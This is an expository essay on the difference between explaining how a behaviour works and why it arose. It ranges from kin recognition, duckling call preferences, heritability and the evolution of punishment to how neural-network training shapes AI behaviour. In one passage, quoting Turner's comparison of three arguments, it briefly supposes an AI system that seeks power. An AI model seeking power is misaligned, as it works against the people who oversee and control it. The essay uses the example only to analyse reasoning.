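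Moral opposition to incest rose with the years people had spent living with a sibling of the opposite sex, but not with years spent living with one of the same sex (a correlation of −0.01, in 30 people). If the cause were that stable or religious families both keep children together for longer and teach them to disapprove of incest, opposition should have risen with either kind of sibling. Years together predicted help and aversion even towards siblings whom people believed to be adopted or step-siblings.

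Here too, knowing the mechanism lets us predict errors that knowing the function doesn't. People don't need to avoid unrelated partners to avoid inbreeding. But in societies where unrelated children grew up together, sometimes because their families had arranged for them to marry, earlier researchers had found that they married each other less often, or that their marriages had fewer children and more divorce and infidelity. A system that uses shared childhood as a cue to kinship would produce this pattern.

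The evidence has weak points. Nobody observed the mothers with their babies. Instead, the researchers counted the first cue as present if someone had lived with a sibling from the sibling's birth and was certain they had the same mother. This was true of 84% of older siblings, so if the share was similar in the 128 pairs, the comparison depends on only about 20 pairs without the cue. Those pairs probably came from families that were unusual in other ways. Lieberman and colleagues warn that an unknown cue closely correlated with theirs could be responsible. Parents also often tell older children to look after a new baby, which might explain some of the help but would hardly explain the disgust.

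In Marr's terms, they have evidence about the algorithm but none about its implementation. Their "kinship estimator" is a box in a diagram, and they did not look for the brain cells that carry out its function. Their model is a sketch, like the account of niceness, but it is detailed enough to make predictions that could have failed.

I think the study supports Cosmides and Tooby's answer. Without kin selection theory, it is hard to see why anyone would have checked whether seeing a newborn with one's mother cancels the effect of years spent together. But these cues don't follow from the theory alone. The researchers also had to make assumptions about how mothers cared for children in ancestral foraging groups, and their diagram allows for other cues, such as physical resemblance. If resemblance had turned out to be the main cue, they would have had to give up their account of the mechanism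 but not kin selection theory.

### Darwin's moth

Charles Darwin knew of an orchid from Madagascar, *Angraecum sesquipedale*, that keeps its nectar in a spur nearly 30 cm long. If the orchid reproduces, something must pollinate it, and only an insect with a long enough proboscis (a tubular tongue) could reach the nectar. Reasoning from function, Darwin predicted in 1862 that such a moth must live in Madagascar. Naturalists found it more than four decades later. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use this case as a model of scientific prediction.

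Darwin predicted how long the moth's tongue would be and where the moth would be found, and he could easily have been wrong. But his argument did not require a selection history. It depended only on the flower reproducing and having nectar at the bottom of a long tube, so someone who thought God had made the orchid could have reasoned the same way. Darwin also did not predict how the moth finds the flower, how it uncoils its tongue or how the tongue grows.

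The prediction does narrow the possible answers to those questions. A proposed drinking mechanism must be wrong if it could not draw nectar through a tube about 30 cm long. Several mechanisms might still be able to, and a biologist would have to examine the moth to find out which it uses.

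## What "hard-coded by evolution" leaves out

A selection history also leaves open how far genes specify a behaviour and how far the animal acquires it during its life. People often skip from "selection favoured this behaviour" to "evolution hard-coded it", as if the genome contained an instruction for the behaviour itself.

A 2022 online post about limerence, the obsessive early stage of being in love, mentioned a "hardcoded override" in the human mind. Turner, whose remark about screening off comes from the same discussion, objected. The post's writer replied that the paragraph was partly a joke, but that people do reliably behave in certain ways in certain situations. The writer asked whether Turner had any explanation for this other than that evolution had selected for a strong drive to behave that way.

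Turner said he did, but did not give it there. He also argued that "evolution hard-coded it" should not be accepted by default, because it is the first explanation people think of, and not having thought of another yet is only mild evidence for it. He added, much as Cosmides and Tooby had said of behaviour, that selection doesn't act directly on a motive such as wanting to settle down at the age of 23.

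Turner then compared three arguments. The first is that most people want to punish those who wrong them, so evolution hard-coded an impulse to punish. The second is that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, is bad at parity checking (telling whether a string of ones and zeros has an odd or even number of ones), so its designers built in machinery to make it bad at this. The third is that an AI system seeks power, so its designers hard-coded it to value power. Turner thought the three arguments were about equally valid, and that none of them was very valid.

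The argument about parity is plainly wrong, since nobody at OpenAI had any reason to build such machinery. The same argument also fails for an ability that the designers did want. GPT-3 writes grammatical English, although nobody wrote the rules of grammar into it. This second example matters because parity alone might be an unfair comparison, since nobody wanted GPT-3 to fail at parity, whereas selection may well have favoured punishing cheats. The post's writer conceded that they had meant something less specific by "hardcoded" and had not considered which mechanisms were plausible.

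### From gene to behaviour

Changing one letter of DNA can keep an adult's intestine making lactase in only a few steps, but many more steps separate a gene from a behaviour. Nearly all the cells in an embryo have the same genes, but they transcribe different ones, so some become nerve cells and others become muscle or skin. The young nerve cells move into position and grow fibres, which follow chemical signals to other parts of the brain and form connections there. Activity in the developing brain then strengthens some of these connections and removes others, and once the senses work, sights and sounds contribute to that activity. Learning keeps changing the connections throughout life. A mutation can alter a behaviour by acting at any of these stages.

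The human genome is too small to list all the connections in a finished brain. It has about 3 billion letters, each one of four possibilities, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits of information. A human brain has roughly 80 billion nerve cells and 100 trillion connections. Picking out one cell from 80 billion takes about 36 bits, so a list of where every connection ends would need about 3,600 trillion bits, or 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

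However, a short set of instructions can produce an elaborate structure. The genome doesn't list the position of every heart cell either, yet hearts turn out much alike. So this calculation rules out a complete wiring list in the genome, but we can't use it to determine which behaviours depend on learning.

Chicks normally prefer the calls of their own species. *When sounds come alive* describes how researchers transplanted developing neural tubes, the tissue that becomes the brain and spinal cord, from quail embryos into chicken embryos. The resulting chicks preferred quail calls, so something about the tissue must help produce the difference between the two species. The result doesn't show whether the tissue was already tuned to quail calls or became tuned as it developed, even though it looks like a good case of hard-coding.

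### Gottlieb's ducklings

A mallard uses a special call to get her new ducklings to follow her out of the nest. Ducklings prefer this call to those of other species, even if they hatched from eggs kept in isolation and have never heard it. The psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb asked what an isolated duckling does hear, where many people would have called the preference innate and stopped there. According to *Developmental and dynamic systems*, he noticed that ducklings start calling while still in the egg, so even an isolated duckling hears itself.

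Gottlieb prevented some embryos from making any sound. After hatching, these ducklings showed no preference for the mallard call. When he played a chicken's call to muted embryos before they hatched, they later preferred that call. So muting had not deafened them or made them unable to form a preference.

The rhythm of the sound matters. The mother normally calls at 3.7 notes per second. Ducklings developed the usual preference for her call if they had heard embryonic contact calls at 4 notes per second, but calls at 2.1 or 5.8 notes per second had no more effect than silence. Hearing the right calls just after hatching worked as well as hearing them before, as long as the experimenters waited 48 hours before testing. Ducklings tested after 24 hours behaved as if they had heard nothing.

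An isolated duckling comes to prefer its mother's call by hearing its own calls, which have a similar rhythm. Genes still matter because they help build a voice that calls at the right rate and a brain that hearing this voice can tune. Selection could favour this arrangement because a duckling in the wild can hardly avoid hearing itself. Its own voice also seems to protect the preference. In ducklings that can call, a chicken's call disrupts the preference for the mallard's only after 11 to 30 hours of exposure.

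Other birds show similar effects. Lickliter and Stoumbos (1992), in *Modification of Prenatal Auditory Experience Alters Postnatal Auditory Preferences*, changed the rate of the calls that bobwhite quail heard in the egg, and this changed the hatchlings' preference for the maternal call. *Exposure to calls before hatching affects the post-hatching behaviour of domestic chickens* notes that sounds heard in the egg can even alter how birds respond to calls they did not hear there. *Prenatal auditory learning in avian vocal learners and non-learners* found that embryos of several species respond more strongly to their own species' calls. After Gottlieb's work, we would need to know what those embryos had already heard before concluding that the response is innate.

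Gottlieb's experiments identify an experience that the preference depends on, so we can predict what happens if that experience changes. They don't identify the nerve cells that the experience changes, so we still have only an outline of the mechanism.

### A chick's crude preference

Domestic chicks imprint much as goslings do, and *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) reviews experiments on a region of their forebrain called the IMM. Destroying the IMM removed chicks' learned preference for a coloured box or cylinder. But it only partly removed the preference of chicks that had imprinted on a stuffed jungle fowl, which resembles the chicken's wild ancestor. Something other than the learning in the IMM was also attracting them to the fowl.

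Researchers took the stuffed fowl apart to find out what attracted the chicks. *Selective response of the nucleus taeniae of the amygdala* reports that chicks prefer a whole fowl to a box with small pieces of fowl jumbled on its sides, so the arrangement of the parts matters as well as their colour and texture. The head and neck seemed to be the important parts. *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks* points out that the original evidence for this was mostly indirect. For example, chicks had shown no preference between a whole fowl and a fowl's head mounted on a box. That could be because only the head matters, or because the test was too weak to detect a difference. Later work narrowed the attraction to the arrangement of the eyes and mouth.

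This preference is crude. Chicks will also approach a stuffed duck, or even a stuffed polecat, a predator, without having seen anything like it before. According to *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks*, they are also drawn to red things and to things that move by themselves. Together these preferences are much less specific than a picture of a hen. But the first moving thing with a face that a wild chick sees is usually its mother, and by staying near her the chick learns what she looks like.

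Another simple bias may help a chick learn. In one experiment, chicks could press a pedal to see either red or yellow. After 15 minutes with an object of one colour, they pressed to see the other colour. After an hour with the object, they chose the familiar colour. McCabe explains that a brief liking for slight novelty could lead a chick to look at its mother from several angles and so learn to recognise her from any of them.

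Selection probably favoured chicks that followed their mothers. The claim that evolution therefore hard-coded following the mother is roughly true of the attraction to heads but false of the attachment to a particular hen. Even the attraction to heads needs a trigger, such as handling or exposure to light.

### Can genes attach fear to the idea of death?

The nerves from a chick's eyes grow to roughly the same places in every chick, so genes can help wire a face detector there. In another essay from 2022, Turner argued that genes can't make people afraid of death in the same way.

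To attach fear directly to the idea of death, the genome would have to specify a circuit that becomes active when, and only when, a person is thinking about death. The circuit would have to connect to the cells that represent death in that person's brain. But people learn the concept of death, and Turner thinks we can't predict which cells will come to represent it. Genes can direct nerve fibres only to places that are predictable before the learning happens, so he concludes that genes can't specify the circuit.

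Turner compares this with trying to build an AI system that values trees. The programmers can't write code that counts the trees in the system's model of the world, because before training they don't know which parts of the network will represent trees. He applied the same reasoning to thoughts about seeking power, cheating on a partner and other people's status. He first put the chance that genes can detect several such thoughts at under 4%, later raised it to 8%, and then lowered it to 3%.

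The argument depends on learned concepts having no predictable location in the brain. One could object that brains learn to recognise things in a similar order, starting with edges, then shapes, then people, so the concept of a person might end up in roughly the same place in everyone. Turner answers that people born blind also care about others, even though their brains are organised very differently. This is good evidence that a detector in a fixed place is not the main reason people care about each other, but it doesn't rule out a detector that recognises the concept in some other way.

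The argument also assumes that genes can attach a feeling to a concept only if they contain information about where in the brain that concept will be. Turner's readers challenged this step, which I think is the weaker one. One reader suggested that genes could build a simple detector that responds to roughly the right thing at the right age, after which learning takes over, as in imprinting. Turner accepted this for things that animals can see or hear directly, but he doubted that any simple signal could stand in for the thought that someone is cheating you.

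Another reader pointed out that animals had chemical systems for hunger and fear long before they had a large cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The cortex learns to predict what these older systems will do. So a person who learns to recognise a dangerous-looking stranger with a weapon also learns to expect the bodily state of fear, and imagining the stranger can trigger that state. An abstract idea could acquire a feeling in this way without the genes having to locate that idea in the brain. Turner thought some of this probably happens, but he asked for evidence that it works for abstract concepts.

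If either reader is right, selection could make almost everyone afraid of dying by a less direct route, even if Turner is correct that no gene-built circuit detects thoughts of death. His argument counts much more against that kind of mechanism than against the claim that selection shaped the fear.

### Miller's objection

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that Turner's argument would also rule out genes building hearts and spines. Genes build these without information about an adult's organs, so he saw no reason they should need information about where a concept is in an adult's brain. But unlike a heart's structure, a person's concept of death depends on what that person has learned. Miller's better point was that our failure to imagine how genes could code for a fear of death is no evidence that they can't. Scientists can't trace every step by which genes build a hand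 either.

Miller also gave examples of animals whose genes, in his view, hard-code a fear of death, such as jumping spiders, which have extra eyes that detect predators approaching from behind. Turner agreed that evolution had shaped people to be afraid when death seems likely, and denied only that genes specify a circuit for the thought of death. Miller was talking about traits whose function is to keep an animal alive, and Turner about one possible mechanism, so both could be right about the spider.

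Miller's main objection was about heritability, which measures how much of the variation between people is due to genetic differences. Turner and a colleague, Quintin Pope, were developing a theory that people learn most of their values, starting from simple reward circuitry that genes specify. Miller replied that values are heritable, including quite abstract ones. He put the heritability of political values at about 40%, and cited a 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins, which found an average heritability of 49%. He also argued that if genes only set up a few rewards before birth and experience did the rest, heritability should fall as people grow up. It often rises instead. One review put the heritability of intelligence at about 20% in infancy and 80% in adulthood.

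Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain and whose ideas Turner and Pope had drawn on, found the rise unsurprising. He thinks of the brain as a learning system with innate reward circuitry, which differs from person to person and changes with age, as at puberty. He imagines a girl whose reward circuitry would make her sympathetic to authoritarian politics. As a sheltered child, she never encounters authoritarian ideas. By adulthood she has met many people and read many things, so she is much more likely to have come across authoritarian arguments and liked them. Her genes therefore affect her politics more at 40 than at 10, even though she learned those politics.

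Byrnes also points out that he likes a particular brand of chocolate, a particular river and a particular neighbour, and could name 5,000 more such things. Nobody thinks he has a separate gene for each. Genes that affect taste may help to explain why he likes the chocolate, and a first kiss by the river would probably have made him like it a bit more. He guesses that describing the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions.

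This answers Miller's claim that heritable values are inconsistent with learned ones. Pope guessed that genes explain about half the variation in values, and said the theory was about how they do so. But Byrnes's account is also a sketch, and he admits he doesn't know what reward circuitry would make somebody sympathetic to authoritarianism. The rise in heritability doesn't support his account over Miller's, since genes that acted on political attitudes more directly, but only from adolescence, would also produce a rise.

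### What a heritability figure measures

Heritability is a ratio of variances. If the genetic and environmental contributions to a trait are independent and simply add up, then

h² = V_G / (V_G + V_E),

where V_G is the variance due to genetic differences between people and V_E is the variance due to everything else. Suppose that in some country V_G for height is 30 cm² and V_E is 20 cm². The heritability is 30/50, or 0.6. If a famine then stunts the children in some regions, V_E might rise to 70 cm², and the heritability would fall to 0.3. Nobody's genes have changed, and neither has the way that genes affect the growth of bones.

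Researchers often estimate heritability by comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the DNA that varies between people. In the simplest model, the correlation between identical twins is h² + c², where c² is the effect of growing up in the same family. The correlation between fraternal twins is h²/2 + c². Subtracting one from the other and doubling the result gives

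h² = 2(r_identical − r_fraternal).

If political views had a correlation of 0.5 between identical twins and 0.3 between fraternal twins, the heritability would be 0.4. The calculation uses only the two correlations, so it would give the same answer whether the genes affected the twins' reward circuitry, their intelligence or their looks.

Genes may affect a trait through how other people treat the person who has them. *Heritability* (Byrnes, 2025) repeats a thought experiment by the sociologist Christopher Jencks about a society that despises children with red hair. Their mothers underfeed them, other children bully them and schools discriminate against them, so they grow up with lower IQ scores. In that society, genes for red hair would look like genes for low IQ. Divorce is also heritable, but one person may get divorced after having affairs and another because depression strained the marriage.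 A twin study would combine both routes in one heritability estimate.

A trait can also have low heritability even though genes are essential to it. People grow two arms because of their genes, but most differences in the number of arms come from accidents, so the heritability is low. Gottlieb's ducklings may be a similar case. If practically every wild duckling prefers the mallard call, there is almost no variation for genetic differences to explain, however strongly selection favoured the preference. If the only exceptions were ducklings that somebody had muted, the heritability would be zero.

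For such reasons, Moore and Shenk (2016), in *The heritability fallacy*, call "heritability" one of the most misleading terms in the history of science, and think that measuring it is of little value except in very rare cases. The psychologist and behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer (2024), in *What Does it Mean for Human Behavior to be Heritable?*, agrees that the word wrongly suggests that genes somehow programme our behaviour, but accepts that it stands for a scientifically meaningful idea. His view seems fairer, because if Miller's figures are right, genetic differences do affect people's values by some route. A theory that denied this would then be wrong, but Turner's and Byrnes's theories don't deny it.

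Identifying a genetic variant can help researchers find out how a trait works, as −13910*T did by leading them to the enhancer that keeps LCT active. But thousands of variants affect traits such as schizophrenia and intelligence, and nearly all of them have very small effects. According to Byrnes, Turkheimer doesn't expect studies of these variants ever to explain how the traits work. Byrnes doesn't expect a full explanation either, but thinks the studies could provide useful hints. For example, if many of the variants linked to a disorder affected myelin, which insulates nerve fibres, researchers would have a good place to start looking.

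## Disputes over the distinction in the study of cooperation and development

People can also make the opposite mistake, offering a mechanism when asked why a trait is common. Some biologists accused a group of economists and anthropologists of this in a dispute about why people have the impulse to punish cheats, which Turner had used as an example.

Much of the dispute concerns an experiment that Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002. According to Macmillan's *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*, players in groups of four each received 20 money units and could put any number into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool and divided it equally among the four, regardless of who had contributed. At the end, players exchanged their units for real money.

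If m is the multiplier, each unit a player contributes brings the group m units and returns m/4 units to the contributor. When m is between 1 and 4, every contribution benefits the group but leaves the contributor worse off.

In some rounds, players could also pay one unit to take three away from another player. Sigmund (2007) explains that players knew they would never meet the same person twice, so if a punished player contributed more afterwards, only strangers would benefit. Contributions fell over the six rounds without punishment and rose over the six rounds with it. Vromen (2017) reports in *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* that 84% of the players punished somebody at least once.

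Fehr and Gächter thought that anger and similar feelings towards free riders were the proximate mechanism. They and others, including Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles, used results like these to argue for "strong reciprocity", a disposition to sacrifice resources to reward people who follow social norms and punish those who break them, even without expecting anything in return.

### A motive that itself needs explaining

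Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011) argued in *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences* that researchers on cooperation were conflating how a behaviour works with why it exists. Strong reciprocity, for example, is a motive that can explain why players contribute in laboratory experiments, since they expect others to punish them if they don't. But researchers who use it to explain why cooperation evolved must still explain why selection favoured people with that motive.

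In a haploid model, suppose half of the population punishes cheats, and the other half cooperates but leaves the punishing to others. Both halves benefit equally from cooperation, but punishing leaves punishers with 1% fewer offspring. The ratio of punishers to non-punishers then falls by 1% every generation, and punishers go from 50% of the population to 1% in about 457 generations. So evidence that people punish without getting anything back makes the disposition harder to explain by selection.

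Vromen thinks the critics were right that strong reciprocity is a proximate cause, but wrong to claim that its defenders had presented it as anything else. The critics relied on a passage by de Quervain and colleagues, who asked why people punish norm-breakers when they gain nothing material by it, and suggested that punishing gives them satisfaction. This would be a poor explanation of why selection favored punishment, because selection would also have to explain the satisfaction, but de Quervain and colleagues were looking for a motive. They scanned people's brains, presented the results as evidence about the proximate mechanism, and referred readers to other papers for models of how punishment evolved.

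Those models mostly belong to the theory of gene–culture coevolution, which holds that people first evolved the ability to learn from one another and groups then built up norms that members learned. Group members may refuse to share food with people who break the norms, or to mate with them, so genetic variants that make people readily adopt their group's norms would spread. If neighbours also shun anyone who lets a cheat go unpunished, and the non-punishers in the example have 2% fewer offspring as a result, the punishers have about 1% more offspring than the non-punishers and their share grows.

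This is the right kind of answer to the critics, although strong reciprocity's defenders haven't agreed on the details. *The Effects of Extra-Somatic Weapons on the Evolution of Human Cooperation* mentions several accounts, including one in which groups with more cooperators were more likely to survive threats of extinction. Price (2008) considers the experimental data useful but unconvincing as evidence that human cooperation required selection between groups. Our ancestors may instead have dealt mostly with people they would meet again, in which case punishing a cheat would usually have benefited the punisher. People might then punish strangers in a laboratory for much the same reason that jewel beetles try to mate with bottles. Fehr and Gächter measured what punishment cost in money, so their results don't show how it affected reproduction in the past.

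The defenders of strong reciprocity caused some of the misunderstanding themselves. They often contrasted it with reciprocal altruism, Robert Trivers's theory that selection can favour helping others who will help in return, and described reciprocal altruists as selfish calculators. Vromen objects that Trivers was giving a selection explanation. The motive for helping could just as well be gratitude or generosity as calculation. By treating a selection explanation as a claim about motives, the defenders encouraged their critics to read strong reciprocity as a rival selection explanation.

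### When a trait changes the selection acting on it

In *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) sided with the defenders of the distinction, but for a different reason. They agreed with Mayr that "how" and "why" explanations are not competing alternatives. But they rejected the conclusion biologists often draw from this, that an evolutionary explanation can leave out development, learning and other proximate processes.

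Some critics of the distinction thought bird migration made the two kinds of cause look easier to separate than they usually are. A warbler that flies south doesn't alter the seasons, so we can treat winter as a fixed condition to which the species adapted. But a peacock's tail evolved through the preferences of peahens, and those preferences evolve along with the tail. They depend partly on inheritance and partly on what peahens experience as they grow up. What happens in a peahen's brain when she chooses a mate is therefore both part of the mechanism of her behaviour and part of the reason long tails spread.

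Laland and colleagues call this reciprocal causation. It also occurs when organisms alter their surroundings, which biologists call niche construction. Earthworms change the structure and chemistry of the soil, and the changed soil affects which worms do best, for example through its effects on the organs that regulate their water balance. Earlier worms shaped much of the soil to which today's worms are adapted.

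Another of their cases is the effect of farming on malaria. When people plant crops, they can accidentally create places for mosquitoes to breed. The resulting increase in malaria strengthens selection for genetic variants that protect against it, such as the sickle-cell variant, S. A child with one copy of S is less likely to die of malaria than a child with none, but a child with two copies has sickle-cell disease.

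Let a be the fraction of offspring that malaria costs people with no copy of S, and b the fraction that sickle-cell disease costs people with two. People with one copy have a fitness of 1. Let q be the share of S among all copies of the gene. If people mate at random, the other copy in the same person is also S with probability q, so the average fitness of an S copy is 1 − bq. By the same reasoning, the average fitness of an ordinary copy is 1 − a(1 − q). The frequency of S stops changing when these are equal, which gives

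q = a / (a + b).

Where there is no malaria, a is 0 and selection removes S. Suppose b is 0.9 and farming raises a from 0 to 0.1. Once S has appeared, it will spread until it makes up 10% of the copies of the gene. If people later kill mosquitoes with DDT and a falls to 0.02, S will decline towards about 2%. S can also help sustain malaria, since people who survive the disease can go on farming the same land and maintain the pools that mosquitoes use.

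Any explanation of these changes in q has to include farming and insecticide use, which people learn during their lives. Laland and colleagues are right that such learned practices belong in the evolutionary explanation. But the calculation, like the haploid one, does not show how one copy of S protects a child.

### Two replies, and a dispute about language

Dickins and Barton, whose reply Vromen discusses, argued that "reciprocal" is misleading because it suggests that two things affect each other at the same moment, when in fact the effects occur in sequence, each in one direction. Genes first gave people the capacity to learn from one another, then learning changed their surroundings, and then the changed surroundings affected which genes spread. Dickins and Barton added that nobody can describe such a sequence without first distinguishing proximate causes from ultimate ones.

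Knowing the sequence doesn't settle how much of it an evolutionary explanation should include. The critics of strong reciprocity could start with a population that already has malaria and treat what brought the mosquitoes as background. Laland and colleagues would include the farming, because without it the population would have evolved differently. Vromen points out that the two sides may agree on every fact about what happened. If the question is why S is common in one valley and rare in the next, and the valleys differ only in their farming, the answer has to include the farming.

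Word order in languages is a harder case. Laland and colleagues cite an analysis of language family trees which concluded that cultural evolution is the main influence on it. They also cite laboratory studies in which people learned an artificial language from earlier learners. The learners tended to keep the combinations that were easy to learn, and the language became more structured with each new learner. Some linguists see this process as an alternative to natural selection. Scott-Phillips and colleagues objected that cultural transmission is a proximate mechanism, and that an ultimate explanation would have to show how speaking in a certain way affects inclusive fitness, which counts effects on relatives' reproduction as well as one's own.

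The disagreement is largely about the word "ultimate", whose two meanings Haig had distinguished. Generations of learners can be an ultimate cause of word order if "ultimate" refers to history, but if it refers to reproductive advantage, they can be one only if the word order affected how many children people had.

### Calcott's missing question

The philosopher Brett Calcott thinks that Mayr's two questions are too few. *Why the Proximate-Ultimate Distinction Is Misleading* (Calcott 2013) applies this criticism to the study of cooperation. In an article the same year, Calcott called the distinction a false dichotomy that obscures an important question about evolutionary change. That question may be how mechanisms change over generations, which Calcott had studied in earlier work.

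Even if we knew exactly how anger leads people to punish a stranger at a loss to themselves, and exactly what advantage punishers had, we might still not know how the mechanism for punishment evolved. Perhaps an ancestor hit back only at those who had harmed it, its descendants also hit back on behalf of relatives, and later ones responded in the same way to any broken norm. To describe that sequence, we would have to say which part of the mechanism changed at each stage and how the altered version worked. We couldn't infer this from the selection coefficients, or from a description of the modern brain alone.

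Answering this question takes knowledge of both mechanisms and history, which is a good reason not to divide all of biology into two compartments.

### The lean distinction

Scholl and Pigliucci (2014), in *The proximate–ultimate distinction and evolutionary developmental biology*, defend a "lean" version of the distinction, which separates questions about biological mechanisms from questions about the evolutionary processes that produced them. This version does not imply that development is irrelevant to evolution. They think Mayr could treat development as unimportant only because he made a separate assumption about the variation available to selection.

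Explaining a trait mainly by selection assumes that variation in the trait is abundant, small and undirected, or "isotropic." If salamanders were born with every toe bone slightly longer or shorter, independently of the others, selection could build almost any foot in small steps and would account for nearly everything about its shape. But if salamanders could develop only three kinds of foot, selection could at most favor one of the three, and we would have to study development to find out why those were the options.

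Frogs and salamanders that have lost toe bones during evolution tend to have lost them in different patterns. In the 1980s, Pere Alberch and Emily Gale treated the growing limb buds of one salamander, *Ambystoma mexicanum*, with colchicine, a chemical that stops cells dividing. The treated buds had fewer cells, and the animals grew feet almost identical to those of a smaller species, *Hemidactylium scutatum*. This suggests that the form of the smaller species' foot is a by-product of its small body.

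Scholl and Pigliucci say that the result makes a separate selection explanation of the foot redundant, which is slightly too strong. The experiment shows that a smaller limb bud is enough to produce the foot. Selection might also have favoured that foot for a separate reason, but that claim now needs evidence.

Alberch also suggested that St Bernards often have an extra toe because large dogs have large limb buds, which sometimes pass the size at which another toe forms. Poodles' limb buds never come near that size. Others had proposed that the toe helps a St Bernard walk in deep snow. Alberch's idea is simpler and explains the difference between breeds, but no experiment like the one on salamanders supported it.

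Selection and development both help explain the wing spots of the fruit fly *Drosophila biarmipes*. The spots depend on a gene called *yellow* and a nearby stretch of DNA that evolved to respond to certain regulatory proteins. Unspotted relatives have the same proteins in the same places on their wings, so this arrangement probably existed before the spots did. Selection may explain why the flies have spots, while the older arrangement of proteins explains much of the spots' shape.

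These cases also show a weakness in the appeal to reciprocal causation. Scholl and Pigliucci point out that nearly all organisms affect their surroundings, so if any such effect made the distinction useless, it would almost never apply. The fly's proteins would also matter to the evolution of its spots even if the spots never altered the environment. A better test is how much difference a cause made. When a shed burns down, investigators mention the arsonist's match and leave out the oxygen, although the fire needed both. In the same way, biologists can leave development out of an evolutionary explanation when variation is isotropic and include it when it isn't.

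### Where the debate stands

The philosophers Grant Ramsey and Bendik Hellem Aaby offer another defence, which distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. When a visitor rings a doorbell, pressing the button is the triggering cause, and the electrician's earlier wiring of the bell to that button is the structuring cause. On this reading, the cold front triggered the warbler's departure, while past selection helped produce a bird that responds to cold by leaving. Ramsey and Aaby want to show that the actions of individual organisms can also be evolutionary causes. Past earthworms, for instance, helped structure the conditions in which later worms evolved.

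In *The Debate over Proximate and Ultimate Causation in Biology*, Shan (2024) describes a controversy that has persisted for over 60 years. Some critics call the distinction between proximate and ultimate causes untenable, and others doubt that it helps biologists in their research. Shan recommends a functional approach, which examines what causal concepts do in scientific practice.

Strictly separating the causes would make some explanations worse, because it would keep farming out of the history of malaria resistance and limb buds out of the history of salamander feet. Separating the questions works much better, and even its best-known critics keep it. In *More on how and why*, Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues write that the distinction between "how" and "why" questions "retains explanatory value today", though they blame its influence for the neglect of development.

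None of these objections supports answering "how does it work?" with "evolution did it". If anything, they weaken that answer, because they imply that biologists sometimes need to know a mechanism before they can explain its evolution. Alberch and Gale learned that a smaller limb bud produces a different foot by shrinking the bud, and they could not have inferred this from the advantages of a small body.

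## What "it was trained to do that" explains about an AI model

People often explain an AI model's behaviour by saying that it was trained to behave that way. They might say that a chatbot is polite because its developers rewarded polite answers, or that it invents references because it learned from text full of references. These training explanations account for a model's behaviour by the data and objective its developers used. Many are true, but like selection explanations, they describe how a behaviour arose, and people can easily mistake them for descriptions of how it works.

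Nearly all current AI models are neural networks. A network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple operations, mostly multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. They start out random, and training adjusts them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) lists four things that characterise such a system: its architecture (how the operations fit together), its data, an objective that measures its performance, and a rule for updating the weights.

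### One step of training

The smallest possible network multiplies its input by a single weight, w. Suppose w is 1, and the training data pair an input of 2 with a correct output of 6. The network outputs 2. The loss, which measures how wrong that is, might be the squared error, (2 − 6)² = 16.

The gradient is the slope of the loss, or how fast the loss rises as the weight rises. For input x it is 2(wx − 6)x, which comes to −16. The slope is negative, so raising w will lower the loss. The update rule is

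θ ← θ − η∇L,

where θ stands for all the weights, ∇L for the gradient of the loss with respect to each of them, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. With η at 0.05, w rises from 1 to 1.8, the output from 2 to 3.6, and the loss falls from 16 to 5.76. After enough repetitions w settles at 3.

Large language models learn by more elaborate versions of the same rule, applied to billions of weights. In the first phase of training, the network gives a probability to every possible next word in a text. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. If an update raises p from 0.2 to 0.5, the loss falls from 1.61 to 0.69.

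Developers then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer and receives a score, called a reward. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes the usual arrangement. A program or another model compares the answer with the correct one and assigns the reward, and training raises the reward that the model can expect on average. In the simplest algorithm, the update after answer y to question x is

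θ ← θ + ηr∇ln π(y | x),

where r is the reward and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gave to that answer. A reward of 1 makes the answer more likely next time, and a reward of 0 leaves the weights alone. The reward sets the size and direction of the step, but the model need not receive it as an input.

### Different weights with the same loss

Over n training examples, the loss is

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ),

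where f(xᵢ; θ) is the network's output for the i-th input, yᵢ is the correct output and ℓ is the loss on one example. The weights affect L only through the outputs on training inputs. If two networks give the same outputs on all of those, they have the same loss, whatever happens inside them and whatever they would do with other inputs. This is the many-mechanisms argument about selection, with loss in place of fitness. (Developers often add a penalty for large weights, which works like the cost of running a mechanism.)

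The gradient is less forgiving. By the chain rule,

∇L = (1/n) Σ ℓ′(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ; θ).

The first factor, ℓ′, depends only on the outputs. The second, ∇f, is how much a small change to each weight would change the output, which depends on the network's internal structure. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore change differently at the next training step.

For example, a network might control a greenhouse fan using two thermometers, which read x₁ and x₂. The correct output is three times the temperature. The network multiplies the first reading by one weight, a, and the second by two weights, u and v, so its output is ax₁ + uvx₂. If the thermometers always agree during training, any weights with a + uv = 3 give zero loss.

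Suppose a starts at 0, and u and v start at 0.01. The slope for u is proportional to v, which is tiny, so the second route hardly changes at first while a grows quickly. If the steps are small, a is about 2.96 and uv about 0.04 by the time the loss reaches zero. If the first thermometer later breaks and reads 0 on a day when the second reads 20, the network will output less than 1 instead of 60. Knowing that training made the network accurate is not enough to predict this failure, but also knowing its architecture and starting weights is.

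Once training stops, the architecture and weights determine what the network computes from any input, so given both, the training history adds no information about the output. Researchers with access to a network can have complete information of this kind, which nobody has about a beetle. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight, gradient and intermediate number, and they attribute the difficulty of understanding the system to its complexity. A model's owner can run it on a particular input and see what it does without understanding how.

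### Evolution, development or learning?

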